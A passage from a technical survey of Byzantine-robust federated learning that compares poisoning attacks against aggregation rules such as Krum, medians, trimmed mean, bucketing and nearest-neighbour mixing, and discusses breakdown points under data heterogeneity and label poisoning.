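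The geometric median is the point where the unit vectors towards all the clients' updates sum to zero. A distant update therefore has no more influence than a near one, and four attackers pushing in the same direction can move the result by about $0.3\sqrt V$. If the honest values in each coordinate are normally distributed, the attackers can move the coordinate-wise median by about $0.4\sqrt V$ and the trimmed mean by about $0.5\sqrt V$.

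**Krum.** Whether Krum selects a false vector depends on its distance from the honest vectors, not its direction. When tuned, ALIE and inner-product manipulation can therefore place their vectors equally far from the mean, which fits their nearly identical results. An honest vector is typically $\sqrt V$ from the mean too, but Krum can select different honest clients in different rounds, whereas the attackers push the same way every time. The sign-flipped vector has a fixed length and lies $2\lVert\bar g\rVert$ from the mean, so Krum selects it only when $V$ exceeds about $2\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$. The model then moves backwards and the gradient generally grows, until Krum selects honest clients again. This partly undoes the attack, which would explain why accuracy still reached 51%.

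**Geometric median.** Lengthening the false vector beyond a certain point does no further damage, so the damage depends on its direction. Sign-flipping and inner-product manipulation both push directly against $\bar g$, and their results differ by no more than the variation between seeds. ALIE's shift does not depend on the direction of $\bar g$, and it left the geometric median at 92%.

**Median.** ALIE is milder here for the same reason. Inner-product manipulation does slightly more damage than sign-flipping because the median may stop at the sign-flippers' value, $-\bar g$, whereas a larger negative multiple pushes it further. The normal distribution makes the median look better than it is, because at $\alpha = 0.1$ only a few clients hold many examples of a given digit, and the median tends to ignore them even without an attack.

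With 17 clients, the trimmed mean averages the middle nine values in each coordinate. If all four attackers' values fall inside the honest range, they can make up four of those nine, or 44% of the averaged values, compared with 24% under the plain mean. If the five remaining honest values average $\bar g_k$, sign-flipping then leaves 11% of the gradient in that coordinate, compared with 53% under the plain mean.

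That does not explain why the tuned attack did so much less damage to the trimmed mean than sign-flipping did, leaving accuracy at 70.0% rather than 27.5%. Sign-flipping is inner-product manipulation with $\varepsilon = 1$, so a search for the lowest final accuracy should do at least as much damage if it included that value. But the attackers searched for the greatest distance. Suppose two honest clients hold most examples of some digit and send −4 in one coordinate, while the other eleven send 1. The honest mean is 0.23.

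| Four attackers send | Trimmed mean | Distance from honest mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23, the honest mean | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| −0.23, sign-flipping | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| −10 | −0.11 | 0.34 |

The search would choose the honest mean because it gives the greatest distance, even though only −10 in the table reverses the step. If many coordinates look like this, the tuned attack will often be weaker than a fixed one. Tuned attacks could therefore achieve lower figures than those given.

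Label flipping is harder to explain, especially its near-total success against Krum. The attackers' gradients may have resembled each other more than the honest clients' did, which would have made them the tightest group.

### Bucketing changes the worst attack

Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with two methods that process the vectors before the rule combines them. One was bucketing in random pairs, and the other was their own method, nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM), which Ergisi and colleagues also used in their tests. The table gives the lowest accuracy for each rule and the attack that caused it.

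| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With NNM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 (ALIE) | 36.1 (IPM) | 70.1 (IPM) |
| Median | 19.5 (IPM) | 42.8 (IPM) | 75.2 (IPM) |
| Geometric median | 57.9 (sign-flipping) | 39.8 (ALIE) | 75.3 (IPM) |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 (sign-flipping) | 42.8 (IPM) | 79.0 (ALIE) |

Bucketing raised the geometric median's accuracy under sign-flipping from 57.9% to 91.3% but lowered it under ALIE from 92.0% to 39.8%, so testing only sign-flipping would have made bucketing look successful.

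The difference probably comes from whether attackers can adjust their vectors. Averaging $-\bar g$ with an honest gradient gives a vector that is zero on average, so the contaminated pairs slow training without reversing it. Attackers that can tune their vectors send longer ones to offset the averaging. They also benefit from contaminating a larger share of the inputs, since four attackers can contaminate four of the nine groups. In the rough calculation above, this larger share raises the distance they can move the geometric median from $0.3\sqrt V$ to about $0.9\sqrt V$. The other results for this rule fit this explanation. Bucketing made tuned inner-product manipulation more harmful, lowering accuracy from 65.6% to 44.7%, and made label flipping and mimic slightly less harmful.

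The median and trimmed mean give identical results with bucketing. With nine groups, four of which may be contaminated, the trimmed mean drops the four highest and four lowest values and keeps only the middle one, which is the median.

The choice of defence also changes which attack is strongest on average:

| Before the rule | Sign-flipping | IPM | Label flipping | ALIE | Mimic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
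| Nothing | 41.1 | 41.3 | 44.2 | 61.8 | 84.4 |
| Bucketing | 60.2 | 41.6 | 73.2 | 49.1 | 95.4 |
| NNM | 84.7 | 75.1 | 93.9 | 79.8 | 97.1 |

Against either method, sign-flipping falls to third place, behind the two tuned attacks.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

With 17 clients, 4 of them attackers, NNM replaces each vector with the average of the 13 vectors closest to it. At least nine of those must come from honest clients. An attacker's vector can enter an honest client's average only if it is closer to that client's vector than the honest vector it displaces, which limits how far it can pull the average.

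Allouah and colleagues proved that after mixing, the honest clients' vectors lie at a mean squared distance of at most $\frac{8f}{n-f}V$ from the original honest mean. It follows that a rule with robustness coefficient $\kappa$ has, after NNM, a coefficient of at most

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa + 1) .$$

This bound approaches zero as the share of Byzantine clients approaches zero, even for Krum and the medians, whose own coefficients don't shrink to zero. With one attacker among 100 clients, it lowers Krum's proved limit from 6.1 to 0.57.

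For the 17 clients in the experiment, however, adding NNM makes the bound worse, raising it from 8.7 to about 24 for Krum and from 3.9 to 12 for the trimmed mean. For Krum, the formula gives an improvement only when fewer than about one in ten clients are Byzantine. The theorem therefore does not explain the large gains measured in the experiment. The paper acknowledges a similar gap for the trimmed mean, whose coefficient already shrinks at the best possible rate, and suggests that average-case analysis might explain why NNM still helps it.

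NNM does not improve every result. Under ALIE it lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92.0% to 81.3%, and bucketing did better than NNM with the geometric median under sign-flipping, label flipping and mimic. The argument for NNM is based on its lowest accuracies, which are between 70% and 79% for all four rules.

Allouah and colleagues object to bucketing mainly because it reduces the differences between vectors only on average over random shuffles. For any shuffle, there is a set of vectors that it fails to bring closer together, even with no attackers present. If every pair contains two identical vectors, for example, averaging changes nothing. They argue that rounds where bucketing fails in this way give attackers their best opportunity. NNM uses no random shuffle, so its bound holds in every round.

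This is a sound objection to relying on bucketing for a guarantee in each round, but it is weaker for training as a whole, because attackers do not choose the shuffle and an unlucky round may do little harm among hundreds. Measurements on CIFAR-10 support the objection more directly. With 2 attackers among 17 clients, the error in estimating the honest mean, relative to the spread of the honest vectors, was consistently smaller and fluctuated less with NNM than with bucketing. In the same setting at $\alpha = 1$, ALIE limited the median and the geometric median with bucketing to about 10% accuracy, while the other four attacks were much weaker.

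NNM's lowest accuracies on MNIST do not hold for harder data. On identically distributed CIFAR-10 data, Ergisi and colleagues found that five rules with NNM, momentum and FedAvg all kept about 80% accuracy under their worst attack. When client data differed strongly ($\alpha = 0.1$), the rules other than ProDiGy often did no better than guessing.

### The same attack names in an earlier benchmark

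Li and colleagues had already tested sign-flipping and ALIE on MNIST at $\alpha = 0.1$, with 5 attackers among 20 clients. The rules, dataset and Byzantine share are almost the same as in *Fixing by Mixing*, but the results (again in per cent) differ greatly.

| Rule | Sign-flipping, Li and colleagues | Sign-flipping, Allouah and colleagues | ALIE, Li and colleagues | ALIE, Allouah and colleagues |
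|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 66.4 | 51.2 | 93.8 | 10.2 |
| Median | 52.4 | 28.0 | 92.9 | 68.7 |
| Geometric median | 49.1 | 57.9 | 93.7 | 92.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 76.9 | 27.5 | 92.5 | 76.2 |

The studies differ in their networks, training lengths and attacks. In the earlier study, each sign-flipping client reversed its own gradient. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the clients' gradients point in many directions, so the reversed gradients do not all push the model the same way, whereas four copies of $-\bar g$ do.

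With ALIE, the size of the shift probably matters most. For 5 attackers among 20 clients, ALIE's formula gives a shift of $z \approx 0.25$ standard deviations in Zhang and colleagues' version and about 0.5 in the original, while a tuned attack can use about 1.4 against Krum. The small shift helped Krum and the geometric median, which reached only 78.6% and 57.6% accuracy without an attack. A false vector only 0.25 to 0.5 standard deviations from the mean is a better estimate of $\bar g$ than a typical honest gradient, so a rule that selects it learns faster than one that selects an honest client.

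The label "worst attack" can also mislead when a defence already fails without an attack. On CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 0.1$ with FedSGD, Krum and the median stayed at 10% accuracy even when every client was honest, so no attack could make them worse.

### FedSGD and FedAvg

Changing the training algorithm can reverse the ranking of the attacks. The next table takes Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results on identically distributed data and averages them over the eight robust rules they tested.

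| Attack | FedSGD | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|
| ALIE | 24.1% | 76.9% |
| Random noise | 31.4% | 59.6% |
| IPM, $\varepsilon = 100$ | 40.3% | 54.5% |
| Sign-flipping | 61.1% | 48.8% |
| Label flipping | 61.7% | 72.7% |
| IPM, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 62.1% | 65.4% |

ALIE drops from the strongest attack to the weakest, while sign-flipping rises from fourth to first. After 50 local steps on similar data, the honest updates point in almost the same direction, so their spread is small compared with their mean, and ALIE's shift shrinks with that spread. The sign-flipping clients reversed every local step, which can make their updates much longer than honest ones.

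### Rankings across 17 defences

Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, testing 15 attacks against 17 defences on two datasets. They used FedSGD and FedOpt. In FedOpt, clients take several local steps and the server applies their average change with its own learning rate. They note that some papers call this FedAvg when the server's rate is 1. Each figure in the table is a percentage for MNIST, averaged over the defences.

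| Algorithm and data | No attack | Sign-flipping | IPM | ALIE | Min-Sum | Mimic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedSGD, identical | 96.9 | 51.5 | 67.3 | 88.7 | 87.9 | 95.9 |
| FedSGD, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 93.7 | 42.3 | 42.1 | 31.6 | 26.0 | 91.2 |
| FedOpt, identical | 98.5 | 81.4 | 71.2 | 53.1 | 91.0 | 96.9 |
| FedOpt, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 91.4 | 56.6 | 45.0 | 56.8 | 24.5 | 90.8 |

With identical data and FedSGD, sign-flipping was the strongest attack and Min-Sum one of the weakest. At $\alpha = 0.5$, Min-Sum became the strongest, as expected, because its size depends on the differences between honest gradients.

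In these figures, sign-flipping did more damage when client data differed, although Zhang and colleagues write that heterogeneity makes it less effective. The accuracy lost to sign-flipping rose from 45 points on identical data to 51 at $\alpha = 0.5$ with FedSGD, and from 17 to 35 with FedOpt. Heterogeneity did make random noise less effective on MNIST. On identical MNIST data, ALIE did much more damage under FedOpt than under FedSGD, although Zhang and colleagues report that every model-poisoning attack does more damage under FedSGD. The opposite happened with ALIE on CIFAR-10 in the earlier benchmark, so local steps do not consistently weaken it.

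The dataset also matters. On CIFAR-10, random noise, sign-flipping and the attack of Fang and colleagues did the most damage on average, while ALIE did almost none. The paper attributes ALIE's weak effect to the small $z$ that its formula produces, and recommends tuning $z$ by hand.

Sign-flipping averaged 56% over both datasets, almost the same as the attack of Fang and colleagues. It did more damage than inner-product manipulation (61%) and ALIE (64%). Zhang and colleagues attribute the success of simple attacks partly to defences that look for outliers without using a robust statistic such as the median. The comparison includes several defences against backdoors, and a different mix of defences could give a different order.

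Bucketing followed by Krum had the lowest average accuracy of the defences on both datasets, 38.5% on MNIST and 41.1% on CIFAR-10. Plain averaging did better, with 62.4% and 57.2%. FLTrust had the highest, 92.0% and 72.0%, but it needs the server to hold clean data.

### When clients add noise for privacy

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) varied heterogeneity more finely in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*. Under local differential privacy, each client randomises its own update so that the server can learn little about any one example. In one group of their attacks, malicious clients train to increase the loss instead of reducing it, much like sign-flipping at every local step. An adaptive version also keeps the false update close enough to the honest ones for the server's rule to accept it.

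Wang and colleagues tested values of $\alpha$ from 1 to a million on MNIST with 20 clients. With MultiKrum and two of the three privacy methods, two attackers were enough to stop training from converging at $\alpha = 1$, 10 and 100. With the trimmed mean, the model did better at $\alpha = 1$, where client data were more uneven, than at $\alpha = 100$. With one of the privacy methods, three attackers reduced its accuracy by only about 10% at $\alpha = 1$ and 10. They suggest that attackers with very uneven data produce uneven updates, which the trimmed mean is more likely to discard. With 15% of clients Byzantine, MultiKrum was a stronger defence than the trimmed mean when client data were nearly identical, but a weaker one when they were not.

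*Fixing by Mixing* classes their most heterogeneous setting, $\alpha = 1$, as only moderate, so the result may not extend to $\alpha = 0.1$. The result also depends on attackers using their own data. Four copies of $-\bar g$ are not uneven in this way, and they reduced the trimmed mean's accuracy to 27.5%.

The privacy noise helps attackers because it widens the spread of client updates, which makes malicious updates harder to detect. At the strictest privacy setting tested, compromising 5 to 10% of clients was enough for a highly effective attack on the same two privacy methods, even with a robust aggregation rule.

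### What a fixed list of attacks can show

Researchers increasingly report a defence's lowest accuracy across a list of attacks. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) builds this measure into a software library for testing defences. The library records the highest accuracy reached during training under each attack, then reports the lowest of these. It also tunes ALIE and inner-product manipulation by distance from the honest mean, as in *Fixing by Mixing*, so it has the same weakness as that paper's search.

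A defence's lowest accuracy across attacks is a better summary than its average, which can hide a complete failure. But González and colleagues go too far in calling it "an attack-agnostic measure of robustness", since it depends on which attacks the user chooses. In one comparison in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), the geometric median kept between 90.7% and 96.7% accuracy under five attacks but fell to 9.15% under a sixth, labelled BF, probably for bit flipping. Without BF, the geometric median's lowest accuracy would have been 90.7%.

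The lowest accuracy in such a test is an upper limit on the defence's worst-case accuracy, apart from random variation between runs, because adding an attack can lower the figure but never raise it. A low score therefore proves that a defence can fail, but a defence may score well only because the test left out an attack that works against it.

The proofs do not rule out worse attacks than these. For 17 clients with 4 attackers, they limit the error in the aggregate to about $2.9\sqrt V$ for Krum and both medians and $2.0\sqrt V$ for the trimmed mean. In the rough calculation above, the attacks caused errors of $1.4\sqrt V$ against Krum and at most $0.5\sqrt V$ against the others. By limiting this error, the proofs also limit the size of the gradient at the end of training, but they do not guarantee any particular accuracy.

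## How many sign-flipping clients can be tolerated when data differ

The theory of robust averaging allows for any Byzantine minority, but when clients' data differ, training can fail well before attackers make up half the clients. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues tested this with ten honest clients, each holding images of a different MNIST digit, and between one and nine sign-flipping clients. The server trained a logistic regression model, a classifier without hidden layers, for 500 rounds. It applied nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM), followed by Krum, the median, the geometric median or the trimmed mean.

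Training failed to converge with all four rules once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine. With ten honest clients, adding a fourth attacker was enough to cross that threshold because it raised the Byzantine share from 23% to 29%, although even nine attackers would still have been a minority.

### Attackers that pass for unusual clients

In the earlier example with 100 clients, momentum could not distinguish attackers from ten honest clients with unusual data. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this problem limits every algorithm, with or without momentum.

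Their argument also works with 100 clients, here training a model with one parameter $\theta$. Ninety clients have the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and send the gradient $\theta$. The other ten send $\theta - 10$, which is the gradient of $\tfrac12\theta^2 - 10\,\theta$. There are two possibilities:

- All 100 clients are honest. The mean gradient is $\theta - 1$, and the best model is $\theta = 1$.
- The ten are Byzantine and only pretend to have such data. The honest mean is $\theta$, and the best model is $\theta = 0$.

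The server receives the same vectors in each case, so any algorithm returns the same model. The best compromise is $\theta = \tfrac12$, where the honest gradient has length $\tfrac12$ in both cases.

In general, if the heterogeneity $V$ can be as large as $\zeta^2$, every algorithm has a problem on which the squared length of the honest gradient at its final model is at least

$$\frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{4}$$

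on average. In the example $\delta = 0.1$ and $\zeta^2 = 10$, which gives 0.25, the square of $\tfrac12$. Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that robust rules with bucketing and momentum achieve an error of the same order, so only the constant leaves room for improvement.

*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses the same idea for a server that works only with the output of a given robust rule. It shows that such a rule can return identical vectors for two problems with different minima, so every method built on the rule must fail on at least one of them.

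### Heterogeneity that grows with the gradient

The bound $\delta\zeta^2/4$ assumes that $V$ never exceeds a fixed value. Under that assumption, heterogeneity increases the error but leaves the breakdown point at one half. Allouah and colleagues use an example with two clients to show why $V$ can exceed that value in least-squares regression.

Two clients each have one example $(x, y)$ and the loss $\tfrac12(\theta x - y)^2$. One holds $(1, 0)$ and the other holds $(0, 1)$, so their gradients are $\theta$ and 0. The mean gradient is $\theta/2$ and the variance is $V = \theta^2/4$. Because $V$ grows without limit as $\theta$ moves away from zero, no fixed bound on it holds for every model.

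$(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity replaces the fixed ceiling with

$$V \le G^2 + B^2\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$$

at every $\theta$. The constant $G^2$ covers disagreement that remains even where the mean gradient is zero, and $B^2$ covers disagreement that grows with the mean gradient. In the two-client example, $\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$ is also $\theta^2/4$, so the condition holds with $G = 0$ and $B = 1$.

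Allouah and colleagues also give a formula for convex client losses. If $L_{\max}$ is the greatest curvature of any honest client's loss and $\mu$ is the least curvature of their average loss, the condition holds with

$$B^2 = \frac{2L_{\max}}{\mu} - 1$$

and with $G^2$ equal to twice the mean squared length of the clients' gradients at the best shared model. This value of $B^2$ is cautious. It gives 3 in the two-client example, where 1 is enough, and it never falls below 1, even if all clients have identical data and the true value is 0.

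### The breakdown point

Under this condition, no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless

$$\delta < \frac{1}{2 + B^2} .$$

The limit is the usual one half when $B = 0$ and falls to one quarter when $B^2 = 2$, the share at which the MNIST experiment failed.

An example with 20 clients, up to five of them Byzantine, shows where the formula comes from. Five clients pull a parameter towards a distant value $z$, five pull it towards 0, and the other ten hold data that hardly depend on it. The best model is close to $z$ if the five clients pulling towards 0 are Byzantine, and at 0 if the five pulling towards $z$ are. The other ten clients are honest in both cases, but their data provide almost no evidence about which model is right, so the evidence is split between two groups of five even though 15 of the 20 clients are honest.

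The value of $B^2$ determines whether such a problem can arise. If $f$ honest clients send the same vector and the other $n-2f$ send zero, then

$$\frac{V}{\lVert\bar g\rVert^2} = \frac{n-2f}{f} ,$$

which is 2 for these numbers. The condition permits this problem if $B^2$ is at least that large, which is the same as $f/n \ge 1/(2+B^2)$. In the full proof, the indifferent clients pull slightly towards 0. Allouah and colleagues then weaken this pull and move $z$ further away, which makes the error as large as they like. A smaller $B^2$ limits how indifferent those clients can be and therefore how far away $z$ can be.

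Below the breakdown point the error is finite, but the squared length of the honest gradient can still be at least one quarter of

$$\frac{f\,G^2}{n - (2+B^2)f} .$$

The table gives the factor that multiplies $G^2$ in this expression for 20 clients.

| $B^2$ | Breakdown point | $f = 1$ | $f = 2$ | $f = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.056 | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.063 | 0.167 | 1 |
| 6 | 12.5% | 0.083 | 0.5 | no bound |
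| 8 | 10% | 0.1 | no bound | no bound |

Raising $B^2$ from 0 to 6 quadruples the factor from 0.125 to 0.5 when there are two attackers, but increases it by only 50% when there is one.

A server that does not know $f$ may prepare for more attackers than there are, which can also worsen training. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that when a rule is designed for $\hat f$ attackers but only $f$ are present, there are problems on which the squared gradient cannot fall below $\hat f G^2/(n - f - \hat f)$. For 20 clients with two attackers, preparing for six instead of two raises this bound from $0.125G^2$ to $0.5G^2$, the same increase as in the example above.

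Actual rules may not reach the breakdown point, which *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) describes as an upper bound on what is achievable. For gradient descent with a rule whose robustness coefficient is $\kappa$, Allouah and colleagues prove convergence to within a bounded error if $\kappa B^2 < 1$. With the lowest possible coefficient, $f/(n-2f)$, this condition is equivalent to $f/n < 1/(2+B^2)$, but they knew of no rule with that coefficient. For 17 clients, 4 of them attackers, the lowest possible coefficient is about 0.44, which would allow any $B^2$ below 2.25. The proved upper bound on the coefficient of the trimmed mean with NNM is about 12, which guarantees convergence only if $B^2$ is below about 0.08.

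### When the aggregate can point the wrong way

The same condition determines when attackers can reverse a step. Since the aggregate cannot oppose $\bar g$ unless $\kappa V$ exceeds $\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$, reversal requires

$$\lVert\bar g\rVert^2 < \kappa V \le \kappa G^2 + \kappa B^2\lVert\bar g\rVert^2 .$$

If $\kappa B^2 < 1$, moving the last term to the left gives

$$\lVert\bar g\rVert^2 < \frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2} .$$

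Attackers can therefore reverse the step only where the honest gradient is small. If $\kappa B^2 \ge 1$, this argument does not rule out a reversed step, however far the model is from the minimum.

The limit on the right is also the error floor in the convergence theorem. After $T$ rounds with learning rate $1/L$, the average of $\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$ over the rounds is at most

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2} + \frac{2L\,(\ell(\theta_0)-\ell^*)}{(1-\kappa B^2)\,T} .$$

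The two match because each round lowers the loss by at least $(\lVert\bar g\rVert^2 - \lVert R-\bar g\rVert^2)/2L$. The loss is therefore certain to fall as long as $R$ is closer to $\bar g$ than the origin is, and the same condition guarantees the direction. *Fall of Empires* objected that a bound on distance does not guarantee direction. When $\kappa B^2 < 1$, that objection applies only once the gradient is below the floor.

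A simple case of the construction that Ruan and colleagues use for their lower bound shows that the floor can be exact. Two honest clients have the gradients $2\theta + 1$ and $-1$, so the mean is $\theta$ and $V = (\theta+1)^2$. Suppose the aggregation rule makes the largest error that $\kappa$ permits, always in the same direction:

$$R = \theta - \sqrt{\kappa}\,(\theta + 1) .$$

The best model is $\theta = 0$, but training stops at $\theta = 1$ with $\kappa = 0.25$ and at $\theta = 9$ with $\kappa = 0.81$. With $\kappa = 1$, the aggregate is $-1$ everywhere, so $\theta$ increases forever. For $\kappa = 0.25$, the clients satisfy the dissimilarity condition with $G^2 = B^2 = 2$, so the floor is 1, which equals the squared gradient where training stops.

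The factor $1 - \kappa B^2$ also affects speed. With $\kappa = 0.25$ and $B^2 = 2$, the factor is 0.5, so the last term in the theorem's bound takes twice as many rounds to fall to a given size as it would with $B = 0$. Allouah and colleagues also saw slower training under attack in a regression experiment, but they leave open whether every robust method must slow down.

### Models that can fit every client

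If $G = 0$, the floor disappears. Like Fed-NGA's second theorem, this condition requires a single model that suits every honest client, which is often possible with neural networks that have many more parameters than training examples.

For this case, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the honest gradient goes to zero despite the attackers, if

$$B^2 < \frac{1}{60\,c\,\delta} ,$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. As the model improves, the honest gradients shrink together, leaving attackers less and less spread to hide in. The rule has to adjust to the shrinking spread by itself, which centred clipping with a fixed radius does not do.

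In their MNIST experiments, widening the network reduced the measured $B^2$, and the training loss fell faster even with Byzantine clients. But larger models use more memory and communication on phones, and the theorem's condition is strict. For the geometric median with bucketing, the smallest $c$ their proof allows is 16, so $B^2$ must be below about 0.01 when 10% of clients are Byzantine. A larger model also can't always make $G$ zero, because two clients may give the same image different labels, and no model can fit both perfectly.

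### More data from each client

Toso and colleagues derived $G$ and $B$ for regression instead of assuming values for them. In their linear model, client $i$'s outputs are $\theta_i^*$ times its inputs, plus noise, where $\theta_i^*$ is that client's true parameter. They assume that every honest client's inputs have identity covariance, meaning that the input coordinates are uncorrelated and all vary by the same amount. With unlimited data, client $i$'s gradient is then

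$$2(\theta - \theta_i^*) .$$

The difference between two clients' gradients is $2(\theta_j^* - \theta_i^*)$ for any current model $\theta$, so $V$ is constant and $B = 0$. With only $\tau$ examples, a client's inputs do not have exactly identity covariance, and the resulting error in its gradient grows with the distance between $\theta$ and the clients' true parameters. This error makes $B$ positive, and $B^2$ shrinks as $1/\tau$.

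For any fixed $\kappa$, enough examples make $\kappa B^2$ small enough for the proof to hold, so the only remaining limit on the number of attackers is $f < n/2$. But the error bound still has a term proportional to $\kappa\Gamma$, however much data the clients have. Here $\Gamma$ is the average of $\lVert\theta_i^* - \theta_j^*\rVert^2$ over pairs of honest clients.

This does not contradict the breakdown point, because the identity-covariance assumption excludes the problems that produce it. In the 20-client example, ten clients had data that hardly depended on the disputed parameter, so changing it barely affected their losses. Identity covariance rules this out by making every client's loss equally curved in every direction. The two-client least-squares example also violates the assumption, since one client's input is always 1 and the other's is always 0.

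Toso and colleagues note that rescaling the inputs can produce identity covariance if the true covariance is known and invertible. But if clients' covariances differ, each client would need a different rescaling, and the same $\theta$ would then represent a different model for each client.

The amount of data the proof requires is a further obstacle. Each client must draw new examples in every round, and the number needed grows with $(R_x^2+1)^2$, where $R_x$ is the greatest length of an input. If the inputs have identity covariance, $R_x^2$ is at least the number of input coordinates. For images of 784 pixels, $(R_x^2+1)^2$ is therefore more than 600,000, before a logarithmic factor and unspecified constants. Fewer examples may be enough, but Toso and colleagues report no experiments that test how many are needed in practice.

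They extend the result to nonlinear regression by also assuming that all honest clients' inputs follow the same distribution, that predictions change at a limited rate with the parameters, and that the loss has no poor stationary points. They leave fixed local datasets, several local steps per round and partial participation to future work, although all three are common in federated learning.

### Why sign-flipping may be easier to withstand

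The breakdown point applies to the worst attack on the worst problem that the condition allows, so it does not predict when sign-flipping will make a particular model fail. The MNIST experiment is weaker evidence for the formula than the match at one quarter suggests, because the match requires $B^2 = 2$ and Allouah and colleagues do not report a measured value. They estimated $G$ and $B$ for the same kind of model only to compare error bounds. They considered only values of $B^2$ up to the limit set by the breakdown point and chose the one that gave the smallest bound, so the estimate could not have contradicted the theory.

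$G$ and $B$ are not unique either. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that a larger $G$ can compensate for a smaller $B$ over a large enough range of models. For logistic regression on images, the differences between clients' gradients are bounded everywhere, so $B = 0$ is valid with a large enough $G$. The formula then gives a breakdown point of one half, but the error below that point may be large. The failure at a quarter may therefore reflect a large but finite error.

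NNM may also have contributed to the failure. Suppose each attacker sends $-\bar g$, as in *Fixing by Mixing*. When the honest gradients differ greatly, all $f$ attackers can enter every average of $n-f$ vectors, as probably happened in the tests by Ergisi and colleagues. If the honest vectors in those averages are typical, the aggregate is about

$$\Bigl(1 - \frac{2f}{n-f}\Bigr)\,\bar g .$$

With ten honest clients and four attackers, this is $0.2\,\bar g$, and with five attackers it is zero. The plain mean would be $0.43\,\bar g$ with four attackers and $0.33\,\bar g$ with five. Even with nine, it would still point in the right direction, although it would shrink to $0.05\,\bar g$. Allouah and colleagues did not include the plain mean in this experiment, so it is unclear how well it would have trained the model. Attackers could also still reverse the plain mean by scaling up the flipped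 vectors they send.

In another of their experiments, training converged with more than a quarter of the clients Byzantine. Seven honest clients, each with a single data point, trained a linear regression model alongside three attackers, using NNM and the trimmed mean. The attacks tested were sign-flipping, inner-product manipulation, ALIE and mimic. A guarantee at a Byzantine share of 30% would require $B^2$ to be below 1.33. The formula for convex losses gives such a low value only if $L_{\max}$ is less than 1.17 times $\mu$, which is unlikely when each client has one data point.

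Allouah and colleagues also compared the theory with measured losses for 20 honest clients and between 1 and 19 attackers. The predicted error was reliable when attackers were few, and its curve was shaped much like the measured one on a logarithmic scale. When more than a quarter of clients were Byzantine, the predicted error exceeded the loss before training, so it was uninformative. They attribute this to loose constants in the proof. They estimated $\kappa$ from the attacked runs themselves, so the comparison does not test a prediction made in advance.

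The attackers in both impossibility proofs send correct gradients for invented data instead of flipping signs, which is why no server can identify them. A sign-flipping client may be identifiable, at least when losses are convex. Suppose an honest client has the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$. Its gradient rises from −3 to −2 as $\theta$ moves from 0 to 1, so a client that flips this gradient sends 3 and then 2. No convex loss has a gradient that falls as $\theta$ rises, so a server that kept past gradients could exclude the client without comparing it with any other, however many attackers there were. Minibatch noise would make this test less reliable, and it would not work for neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

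## Label poisoning, hospitals and other realistic settings

The breakdown point assumes attackers that can send any vector, and most of the tests so far had attackers controlling at least a tenth of the clients. Many real attackers would be weaker. Some could only mislabel their own data, and others would control only a few phones among millions. By contrast, a faulty hospital in a small medical network may hold half of all the data.

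### Attackers that can only change labels

Users who want to disrupt a spam filter can mark spam as legitimate, but they usually cannot change the software that computes the gradient. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of attack in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*. The clients they studied follow the training procedure exactly, but any share of their labels may be false.

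False labels can change a gradient only by a limited amount, whereas a sign-flipping client can also multiply its vector by a thousand. In softmax regression, for instance, each class has its own weights, and an example with features $a$ gives the gradient $(p_k - y_k)\,a$ for the weights of class $k$. Here $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Relabelling a 3 as a 6 adds $a$ to the gradient for class 3 and subtracts $a$ from the gradient for class 6, so the total change has length $\sqrt2\,\lVert a\rVert$ whatever the current model is.

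Let $A$ be the greatest distance of a poisoned client's gradient from $\bar g$, and $\xi$ the greatest distance of an honest client's gradient from $\bar g$. If $\bar g_B$ is the average gradient of the poisoned clients, the plain mean satisfies

$$R - \bar g = \delta\,(\bar g_B - \bar g), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lVert R - \bar g\rVert \le \delta A .$$

For a robust rule, the corresponding limit is $\rho\,\xi$. The coefficient $\rho$ depends on the rule and resembles the robustness coefficient $\kappa$, but it is based on the most unusual honest client instead of the average one. Peng and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds, the squared length of the honest gradient is at most a constant times $\delta^2A^2$ with the mean and the same constant times $\rho^2\xi^2$ with a robust rule. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error of a lower order than $\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)$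 unless it is given the identities of the poisoned clients. The mean is therefore as good as possible, up to a constant, when $A$ is at most of the same order as $\xi$.

This condition requires very heterogeneous data. For softmax regression, Peng and colleagues proved that it holds if each honest client has only one class, no two honest clients share a class, and all clients' features are of similar size. When clients have similar data, $\xi$ is small but false labels can still make $A$ large, so the theorem does not show that the mean has an advantage.

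The strength of the result also depends on the robust rule. With one poisoned client among ten, the proved value of $\rho$ for the trimmed mean is 1.125, so the mean has the better guarantee as long as $A$ is below about $11\xi$. The best possible rule would have $\rho = 0.125$, and the mean would have a better guarantee than that rule only if $A$ were below $1.25\xi$. When each client holds one digit, the proofs allow $A$ to reach about $8\xi$, but $A$ and $\xi$ were close in the experiments. A robust rule may also do better against false labels than its guarantee suggests, because the guarantee covers far worse attacks too.

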